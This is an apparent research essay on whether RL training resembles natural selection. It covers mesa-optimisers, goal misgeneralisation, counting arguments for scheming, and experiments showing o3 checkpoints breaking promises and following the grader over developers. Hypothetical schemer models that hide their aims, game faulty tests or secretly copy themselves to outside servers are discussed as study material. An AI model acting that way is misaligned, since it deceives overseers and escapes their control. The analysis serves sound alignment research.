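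The objection that updates spread is harder to answer. In replicator dynamics, an output's future probability depends only on its current probability, its own reward and the average reward. In a neural network, every output depends on the same parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probabilities of answers the model has never tried. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a deliberate use of this effect, in which OpenAI researchers used RL to reward desirable behaviour in realistic scenarios and found that it spread to other areas. No scorer had assigned rewards to the outputs in those areas, so training selected them only in a loose sense. Breeding foxes for tameness similarly changed their coats and ears, but each floppy-eared fox still had parents that had passed the test for tameness.

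The Price equation holds despite all this, which makes it weak evidence that RL resembles evolution. Its w measures how probabilities changed, whatever the cause. If someone added random noise to a model's parameters, some outputs would become more likely and others less, and the average of every trait would obey the equation exactly. The same is true of an ordinary step of pre-training. The close match in the language-model experiments shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a limited number of samples, which is useful for auditing, but it does not show that RL is more like evolution than any other way of changing a model.

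A more demanding test would replace w with the reward, which is known before the update, and check whether traits change as their correlation with reward predicts. The results on internal features come closest to this test. Over 20 steps in one small model, a feature's initial correlation with reward generally predicted the direction of its change, but the size and timing of the changes varied between features.

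## What is selected for and what the selected system wants

Selection among outputs explains how often a model does something, but not why. Suppose a company uses RL to train a coding model, and a program runs tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. Imagine three versions of the model that pass every test. The helper wants to give users working code. The score-seeker wants a high score, and working code is the usual way to get one. The schemer wants something unrelated to coding, such as control over large amounts of computing power, and passes the tests for now because a model that fails them will never reach customers. What a model "wants" here means its motivation, the internal pattern that drives its behaviour, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

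Training selects for writing code that passes the tests, and all three models do this. They differ only in motivation, which the training algorithm never receives as an input. They would also get identical scores on a million more tasks of the same kind. Reading their code would not help distinguish them either, since all three may write the same program line for line.

They would come apart in situations that training did not cover:

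| Situation | Helper | Score-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects correct code | Keeps the correct code and reports the fault | Writes whatever the test accepts | Writes whatever the test accepts, while its position depends on the score |
| A user wants code that nobody will score | Writes good code | Has no particular reason to write good code | Writes good code if a poor result could cost it trust |
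| The model could secretly copy itself to an outside server | Stays put | Stays put, unless copying itself would raise its score | Copies itself if it expects to succeed |
| The developer credibly offers a high score for admitting to hidden aims | Has none to admit | Admits that it was after the score | Keeps quiet if its plan is worth more than the score |

These are pure cases, and a real model might mix the motives or misjudge its situation. Even in the pure cases, no single row distinguishes all three models. The faulty test separates the helper from the other two but not the score-seeker from the schemer. A chance to escape would separate those two, but no sensible developer would offer a real one, and a capable schemer might recognise a fake.

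### Learned optimisers and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. It distinguishes what someone optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. An optimiser, in the paper's sense, searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching itself. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too, for instance if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The network may instead be a collection of rules of thumb.

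"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and uses "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word it translates as "below", for a network that is itself an optimiser. The base objective, usually expected reward in RL, is the criterion training uses to choose between networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to choose between its own possible outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that performed well on the training tasks.

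One example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects other than doors, the trained agent might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably beyond it. Inner alignment means closing the gap between these two objectives, while outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

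The coding models show that inner alignment is not always desirable. If the base objective is the test score, the score-seeker matches it best. The helper is technically misaligned with that objective because it would give up some score to deliver correct code, even though it is the model the company wants. If the tests are imperfect, a perfectly inner-aligned model would inherit their flaws. The schemer is an example of what the paper calls deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective well enough to pursue it as a means to something else.

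All this applies most naturally to a model with a definite objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, but they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers soon reproduced something like the red-door maze in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on that version and then moved the coin to random accessible places. They distinguished agents that died or got stuck, which lacked the capability, from agents that missed the coin and went on competently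 to the end of the level. They called the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new situation but its apparent goal was the wrong one.

Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When the coin was in the middle of the level, their agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. But when they spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. A modest change in the training data can therefore determine which of two goals an agent learns when the original data fit both, provided the developer knows what to vary.

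A fairly good score can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come entirely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than from learning to seek coins.

Even "it wants to go right" may attribute too much to the agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a moved coin would not register as unfamiliar.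 These small agents show that reward does not determine which goal an agent learns. They are not evidence about scheming, because scheming requires a model to know that it is in training, and CoinRun does not teach agents this.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

CoinRun's agents got their reward from the coin but pursued neither the coin nor the reward itself. Alex Turner made a similar argument in general terms in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On his account, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a network by reinforcing the computations that preceded it. He concluded that deep RL agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that people should not read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is.

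Turner defined the opposing possibility, a reward optimiser, as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would meet this definition if it chose to receive the reward and skip the pizza. A coding model would meet it if it reliably preferred broken code that passes the tests to working code that fails them. The definition does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly, so behaviour can count as evidence for or against an agent being a reward optimiser.

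In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. It does not cover programs such as AlphaZero, which choose moves by looking ahead through predicted outcomes. For the methods it covers, the essay's argument shows that RL *need not* produce a reward optimiser. Turner's further prediction, that it *will not*, would be wrong if RL regularly reinforced writing to suit the grader.

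### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treat Turner's context-bound patterns, the score-seeker and the schemer as different answers to one question rather than as rival theories of what RL produces. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), they ask which cognitive patterns act during training in ways that most cause those same patterns to have influence in deployment. A cognitive pattern, their unit of selection, is some part of a model's processing that influences its actions.

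The model's main tool is a causal graph, which shows the possible consequences of a pattern's actions and which of them cause which. For the coding model, a much simplified graph is a single chain:

working code → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed model → long-term power

A pattern survives if its actions reliably lead to influence on the deployed model. It can aim at that influence or at any other point in the causal chain, as long as aiming there produces those actions during training.

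Some patterns aim at the early links. One might favour working code, another might agree with whatever the user believes, and another might copy the expected answers into the program whenever the tests are visible. Mallen calls a collection of such drives a kludge. Each drive applies only in its own context, but a kludge tuned closely enough to the training tasks can score as well as anything else. The helper also aims at an early link, but it scores equally well only while the tests accept all correct code and reject everything else.

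Fitness-seekers, including the score-seeker, aim at reward, or at something closely linked to it such as influence in deployment, for its own sake. They may differ in how far ahead they look, a question Mallen took up in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). A model that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to plan an escape, whereas one that could be influenced by a reward years away might behave much more like a schemer.

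Schemers aim at the end of the chain. They pursue influence in deployment because it gives them long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. They treat the middle links only as means and would abandon them for a quicker route.

All three kinds of pattern would lead a model to game a faulty test during training if doing so increased reward, so observing a reward hack is not enough to tell which one produced it. Mallen argues that the difference matters more as models become more capable. A competent reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward, including manipulating people. A model driven by a kludge of habits fitted to the training tasks is less likely to carry out an unprecedented plan well.

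If several patterns earn the maximum reward, selection does not favour any one of them, and the outcome depends on their prior likelihood, meaning how readily training would arrive at each one before reward is taken into account. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes inductive biases as whatever makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another, apart from the data. A simple goal might have an advantage because it frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, or because gradient descent favours simplicity regardless of reward. Only the second is an influence separate from selection, since the first works by raising reward.

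An invented example shows how prior likelihood and selection interact. Suppose the patterns behind helping, score-seeking and scheming start with influence in the ratio 1,000 to 100 to 1, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its average reward. If all three always pass, the ratio never changes. Now suppose that 2% of tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct code, which the helper fails and the others pass. The score-seeker's influence relative to the helper's then grows by a factor of 1/0.98 per round, so it catches up after about 114 rounds. The schemer catches up with the helper after about 342 rounds, but the score-seeker remains a hundred times as influential as the schemer. If the schemer's extra planning reduced its reward by 1%, its influence relative to the score-seeker's would shrink by another factor of ten about every 229 rounds.

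Patterns in a real network share parameters and do not grow separately as they do in this example. Still, the example suggests that a small, persistent scoring flaw can outweigh a large difference in prior likelihood.

Mallen later clarified that the behavioral selection model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect a model's motivations, though he thinks they might even be the main cause of those motivations. A coding model that spent weeks on a project and thought at length about what its work was for could adopt an aim that no training step had favoured. He also expects processes like human cultural evolution to shape motivations during deployment, especially as systems gain better memory, communicate better with each other and gain more control over their own learning. The behavioral selection model is therefore better suited to predicting a model's motivations at the end of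 training than after a year of use.

### Counting possible schemers

The counting argument tries to show that schemers have a high prior likelihood. Carlsmith did not invent it, but he set it out in steps, which apply to the coding model as follows:

1. A non-schemer that earns high reward needs a fairly specific goal. It must want what the tests reward, something that almost always accompanies it in training, or the reward itself.
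2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them. It could want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The proviso in the second step may fail. In the usual story, a schemer passes its tests so that training won't change its goal. Carlsmith doubts this would work well enough, because training keeps adjusting a model even when it performs well, and the adjustments may change its goal. The schemer would also need a good enough chance of gaining power later to justify anything it gives up by playing along. The third step has a more technical problem. The space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so "more" requires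 a way to measure regions of it, and Carlsmith says he uses "count" only as a loose approximation.

Carlsmith is most doubtful about the move to the fourth step, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any model that earns high reward. He calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. He gives a toy calculation in which schemer-like goals outnumber other goals by 2<sup>100</sup> to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve that ratio, 100 extra steps would overcome the odds, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But training can only reduce the ratio if it responds to some difference between schemers and non-schemers. Carlsmith's main candidate is the schemer's extra reasoning about its long-term plan, which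 takes time and effort that could have gone into the task.

He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than human-level, if it is trained with standard pre-training and human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks.

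Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in February 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which ones training finds. They pointed out that a parallel argument would predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns to label pictures as cats or dogs from 900 examples, and 100 more are held back. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to label those 100, all consistent with the first 900, and only one is entirely right. A learner that picked one at random would get about half of the 100 right. Real networks do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

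This defeats the strict version but is less effective against the hazy one. Critics of the reply noted that researchers worked hard on the techniques that now prevent this failure, and that nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming. The two cases also differ because the held-back pictures are of the same kind as the training pictures, and the helper, the score-seeker and the schemer all succeed on new tasks of the same kind as their training tasks. The reply shows that gradient descent is much more likely to find some solutions than others, but not that it is more likely to find helpers.

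*counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is over whether anything known about training gives us such a reason. Carlsmith himself suggests a possible one. A model cannot scheme before it understands that it is in training, and until then reward pushes it towards goals close to the intended one. By the time scheming becomes possible, a coding model may have only a slightly wrong idea of good code. Correcting that idea could take a smaller change than building a long-term goal and the reasoning that connects it to passing tests. But so many goals would lead to scheming that one of them might still take a smaller change to reach, and Carlsmith does not consider the point decisive.

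### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The faulty test in the coding example suggests an experiment in which researchers change what a model believes about the scoring. The helper should keep serving the user, while the score-seeker and the schemer should follow the new scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports a version of this experiment. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) prefers.

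Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be unreliable, because a model might not believe it or might suspect a trap. The researchers instead trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks, that presented the preference as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

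Early trials with a single belief gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, may infer that users like them too. Each copy therefore learned two opposed preferences. In one copy the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops, and in the other copy the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies used comprehensions:

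$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

The gap would be negative for a model that followed users, positive for one that followed the grader, and about zero for one that ignored both.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They compared four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) on three matters of coding style, training 36 copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

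The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish the task. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other wanting honesty. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
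|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make the model much more dishonest than it already was. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty also did little to reduce its dishonesty. The model did become more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership in that case wanted the task completed. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. In a second evaluation, where the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

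These experiments measure how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, not how much it reasons about the grader. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can reason about its overseers and then ignore their preferences. The evidence about reasoning comes mainly from a March 2026 OpenAI post. By the end of capabilities-focused RL, OpenAI's researchers saw reasoning about oversight so elaborate that in some scenarios they could not tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also act with the grader in mind without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

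To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that version. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

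The results come from one RL run, mostly on short tasks, and safety training might change them. The trend is more reliable than the size of any single gap, because a bias in the documents would affect early and late checkpoints alike. The late checkpoint often chose what it believed would be rewarded over what it believed its developers wanted. This resembles Turner's reward optimiser and counts against his prediction that RL will not produce one. It does not conclusively refute the prediction, because he meant agents that value reward for its own sake, and the study's definition also covers models that seek the grader's approval as a means to something else.

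The score-seeker and the schemer would therefore get the same result. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined late o3 reports that people often dismissed the model as merely seeking reward on the current task, and replies that "we can't tell what it is". The traditional way to tell would be an honesty test, such as credibly offering the model a reward for admitting to hidden aims. But according to the same discussion, almost any such conversation set off long chains of reasoning about what the testers wanted the model to think, which could support nearly any interpretation.

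## The argument from human evolution

Talking to late o3 did not reveal what the model was ultimately after. Human beings are easier to question, and selection shaped them too, so writers on AI risk often treat them as an experiment whose result is already in. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
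2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that explain why humans don't.
4. So a trained AI will probably not pursue what its developers trained it for.

### Contraception and sweeteners

Most later writers respond to the version of the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Yudkowsky argues that training a system very hard on an exact, simple criterion does not give the system that criterion as a goal it keeps pursuing in new surroundings. His evidence is humans, whom he calls "the only case we know about", meaning the only time an outer process of optimisation has produced a general intelligence.

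He also thinks the timing matters. On his account, human behaviour stayed roughly in line with fitness even after people took up farming, so there would have been very few early signs of trouble. The two diverged late, when technology, including contraception, arrived far too fast for natural selection to respond. People also began to reflect more on themselves, and culture began to shape them more, so many of the conditions that had tied their drives to reproduction stopped holding at about the same time.

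Yudkowsky also offers a theory of why this should happen again. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and does worse as a result, so almost any selection for competence improves its beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal that has matched the selection criterion in every situation so far. He concludes that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. The CoinRun agents, which ran skilfully past the coin, are a small example. His colleague Nate Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's capabilities leap ahead of its alignment.

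Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and add food to the examples. Soares restated the point on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugary and fatty food led human ancestors to eat healthily, but then technology produced Oreos and Doritos. Sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, is a purer case. Human ancestors got energy from the sweet foods they sought out, but someone drinking a diet cola gets only the sweetness.

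An Oreo still provides calories, though too many. Sucralose and contraception are closer to what worries Yudkowsky, because in both cases people used their intelligence to satisfy a drive without the consequence that had made it useful. Chimpanzees also like sweet things, but they aren't intelligent enough to invent sucralose. By analogy, an AI that cared only about signs of user satisfaction might be a good assistant for as long as helping people was the only way it knew to produce those signs.

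The third premise is that AI training works similarly. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because developers push a system towards the right outputs without knowing which internal structures produce them. Another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, describes both evolution and AI training as blindly adjusting internal parameters to get a required outward behaviour. Critics have many objections to this comparison, and they also dispute the first two premises, although these look at first like plain biology.

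### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala disputed the first premise in his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He illustrates the claim with a breeder who prefers pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 carry one pale and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the intermediate moths and 8 of the dark ones.

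If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, or 45 for each original copy. The dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, or 32.5 for each. These ratios are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, but it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness.

Sotala thinks natural selection works in the same way, except that the environment determines which traits are favoured, and the environment keeps changing. When soot blackened English cities, birds spotted pale moths more easily and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale moths returned. Similarly, some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which gives them an advantage while their rivals have no antidote. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless too,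 until making the toxin is an advantage again. If selection has no constant target, people could not have inherited one. They do still care about things that selection favoured for a long time, such as their children. Sotala therefore reads human history as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently on one thing will keep pursuing it.

A commenter replied that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two moth examples. The breeder's preference for pale moths makes them fit. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour is favoured as a result. This seems right, because "whatever leaves more copies" predicts both the change to dark moths and the change back, while "darkness" predicts only the first. RL can also have shifting targets of this kind. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may win with some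 tactic until its opponents learn to counter it, but the criterion is still winning.

A further problem with the hopeful half of Sotala's argument is that selection does not favour one trait over another if both have the same effects in the situations that actually arise. People described the target as "caring for one's children" after seeing how humans turned out. Beforehand, "caring for small helpless creatures nearby" or "wanting one's genes to spread" would have fitted much of the same behaviour. A developer has the same difficulty, because RL can only reward a model for answers that look caring, whether or not it cares.

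Sotala's main point stands, but it supports the argument more than it weakens it. He says there was never any reason to expect minds produced by evolution to pursue fitness, since fitness was only a summary of which traits did well. Reward in RL is likewise only a summary of how well an attempt did. Sotala later accepted the modest claim that a behaviour, once created, continues regardless of why selection favoured it.

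### Counting humans as a success

The second premise is about what humans pursue, but Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, looks at how widely their genes have spread. He treats the number of copies of the genes that define humans as evolution's utility function, and estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times the score of a typical great ape species. That is plausible, since roughly eight billion people are alive. Cannell thinks critics who point to condoms are complaining about one component of a design whose overall score is close to a record. He adds that if intelligence usually made brains stop serving the spread of their genes, there should be traces, such as ruined cities, of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out.

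Several people replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than maximising the number of copies. This can be bad for the species. To put invented numbers on one commenter's example, suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours but harms everyone's surroundings, so that once the whole population carries it, each member leaves 20% fewer offspring than before. The gene will still spread to everyone, even though the population shrinks as a result.

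Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species. He pointed out that by the relative measure, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would be a great success if all ten carried it. He said humans are not a failure, whichever measure one chooses. One critic objected that anyone can take an extreme outcome of a search and declare that the search was for that outcome all along.

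Cannell's score is consistent with the second premise, because the helper, the score-seeker and the schemer in the coding example had identical scores but wanted different things. If the argument is right, the score should stay high for as long as people's drives still lead to children. The missing ruins are weak evidence too, because there would be none if no other species had ever got that far. Cannell acknowledges the related problem that people could not be here to discuss the matter if their own ancestors had failed early.

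His comparison is more effective against the inference from "humans have other aims" to "the result was a disaster by the original criterion". So far the result has not been a disaster by that criterion, since people with aims other than fitness have spread their genes across the planet. An AI with aims other than its developers' might likewise do much of what they hoped for, but how long that would last depends on whether its own aims continued to require it.

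The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller extends the comparison to all animals with brains. In his analogy, genes stand for future humans, and the brains they build stand for AI that is much faster and more intelligent than its makers. He asks how well brains serve genes, and when he writes of what genes "want", he means only what they behave as though they preferred. Brains generally serve genes well. Across millions of species, animals avoid predators, find food and mates, look after offspring and help relatives, all without any notion of fitness.

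Miller doesn't find this reassuring, because the animals alive today descend from the successes. Over some 540 million years, a vast number of others died because their drives worked against their fitness. Developers of powerful AI cannot fail on that scale. One reader objected that natural selection solves both easy and hard problems by massive trial and error, so the number of deaths doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. The objection is fair, but Miller's account still suggests that drives stay in line with fitness because selection keeps acting on them in every generation, in the environment where the animals live.

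### What birth rates show

Many people want children, and some readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked whether this makes humans aligned with natural selection. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm banks. Most tyrants, who could have fathered thousands of children, did not try. They also point out that birth rates around the world are falling.

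Falling birth rates are less decisive than they seem. A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 usually given for a stable population. The commenter gave no source, and the figure is about three years old, so the margin is probably smaller now. At an average near that level, human drives still lead people to have roughly enough children to replace the population. This doesn't mean that parents are pursuing fitness, since most could have had more children. An average below 2.1 also wouldn't show that people had stopped wanting children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

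People have also limited their number of children for a very long time. Cannell says that condom-like devices go back at least 5,000 years. Sotala points to infanticide among foragers, for whom an extra child can be a dangerous burden. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Sotala argues that people evolved several desires, including desires for sex, for having children and for caring for them, and a way of weighing these that depends on circumstances. Farmers who can put children to work have many, while foragers have few. On this view, small modern families are the result of the same weighing in new conditions, rather than a failure of evolved desires.

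This may well describe the psychology correctly, but the second premise could still be true. A forager mother who can carry only one child at a time may raise more children to adulthood if she gives birth to fewer. If small families in rich countries increased fitness for the same reason, people who had them would on average have more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Where they don't, the old way of weighing desires now reduces fitness.

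Sperm donation is the cleaner test because a donor can have many genetic children without feeding any of them, so the usual reason for having fewer children does not apply. A man who wanted his genes to spread would pay to donate, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that sperm banks pay the donors. Men did not evolve a desire to donate because their ancestors never encountered sperm banks, and understanding what a sperm bank does has not created that desire.

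Natural selection may eventually correct this. If people who badly want children have more of them, and the desire is partly hereditary, it will become more common. Some people who replied to Cannell made this point, and others doubted it would matter, because cultures now change much faster than gene frequencies. The correction would take many generations, during which people could do whatever their present drives and technology allowed.

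### Why evolution produced drives and no wish for fitness

Animals eat because they are hungry and mate because they want to. Biologists call such motives proximate causes, and the reasons selection favoured them ultimate causes. In an older essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky says organisms carry out adaptations that worked in the past, even in a new setting full of cheap chocolate and advertising.

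Humans have dozens of separate drives rather than a single desire for fitness, even though a single desire looks simpler. Part of the reason is the amount of computation that pursuing fitness directly would require. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, Page (2026) imagines an organism designed with this goal. It would have to calculate how every possible action affected its expected reproductive success, which Page considers absurdly demanding for a brain with limited power. Miller doubts that computing power was the main obstacle and puts more weight on the poor information animals have about their future fitness, which is unreliable, slow to arrive and easy for other animals to fake.

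An animal could not learn from its own experience to avoid inbreeding, because the harm appears too late. Mating with a sibling raises the risk that offspring inherit two copies of a harmful gene, but the damage may not appear for months or years, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. Selection can still produce an inborn aversion to mating with siblings, because lineages without it leave fewer descendants.

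Miller illustrates the process with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. The creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks, one to select actions and one to evaluate the creature's situation. The environment supplied no reward. Each creature learned by adjusting its action network to get higher scores from its evaluation network, which its genes fixed for life. Creatures whose evaluation network gave high scores to the wrong things learned harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators, and got better at it with practice. After many generations of selection, the survivors had evaluation networks that gave high scores to food and low scores to predators, though nothing in them represented fitness.

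The other common explanation, that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, is true but incomplete. William Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness only in 1964, and genes cannot easily give a brain a desire for something it has no way to represent. But "as many surviving descendants as possible" is a much older idea and a fairly good stand-in for fitness. Cannell mentions the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines. Selection could have strengthened that kind of desire far more than it did, so the amount of calculation required and the late feedback must explain a good part of the gap.

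### A model that can read its training objective

Neither explanation fits a language model well. The concept is available from the start, since pre-training text covers how developers train and test models, and a coding agent may even be able to read its tests. Feedback can also be quick. When an attempt takes ten minutes, the reward and the update follow soon afterwards. Feedback would be slow for work whose value appears only after months, such as career advice. Developers would then have to reward something they could measure sooner, a situation roughly like that of natural selection and inbreeding.

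People can understand what evolution selects for without wanting it. Biologists who understand inclusive fitness don't generally try to maximise their own, for example by donating sperm as often as they can. But they formed their desires before they learned the concept, and only two or three generations have passed in the roughly sixty years since Hamilton's work, so selection has had little time to act on people who understand what it favours. A language model can already understand what is being rewarded when it goes through thousands of RL updates. Human evolution therefore provides almost no evidence about what selection does to minds that understand the criterion while it is shaping them.

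The o3 experiments provide a little evidence. Over one run of RL, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its grader would reward. If that is typical, step 4 of the argument is ambiguous, because "what its developers trained it for" could mean either the reward they used or the result they intended. A score-seeker does what it was trained for only in the first sense. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the human case, because natural selection has no intentions.

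It also means that two common worries about RL partly conflict. If the argument from evolution is right, a model will end up with drives that merely accompanied reward in training, as a taste for sweetness accompanied getting calories. The worry about score-seekers is that the model will pursue reward itself. A developer who expects stray drives would look for odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, while one who expects a score-seeker would check whether behaviour changes with the grading.

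### How much one species can support

The argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak one is that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants something else. According to a comment in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, the comparison was originally meant to make this point, which is obviously true but needed an example before everyone would accept it. One example is enough to show that something can happen, and humans are a good one, even allowing for everything that Sotala, Cannell and Miller say.

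The strong conclusion is that this nearly always happens, and one case says much less about that. Suppose someone begins with no idea how often selection produces agents with other aims, and treats every frequency q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one observed case, the probability that it happens more than 90% of the time is

$$P(q > 0.9) = \int_{0.9}^{1} 2q\,dq = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$$

The human case nearly doubles the probability that selection "nearly always" fails, from 10% to 19%, but that is still far from establishing the claim. The calculation also assumes that humans are a fair sample of what selection produces and that they count fully as a failure, which Cannell would deny. Other animals add little to the sample because none of them could have represented fitness.

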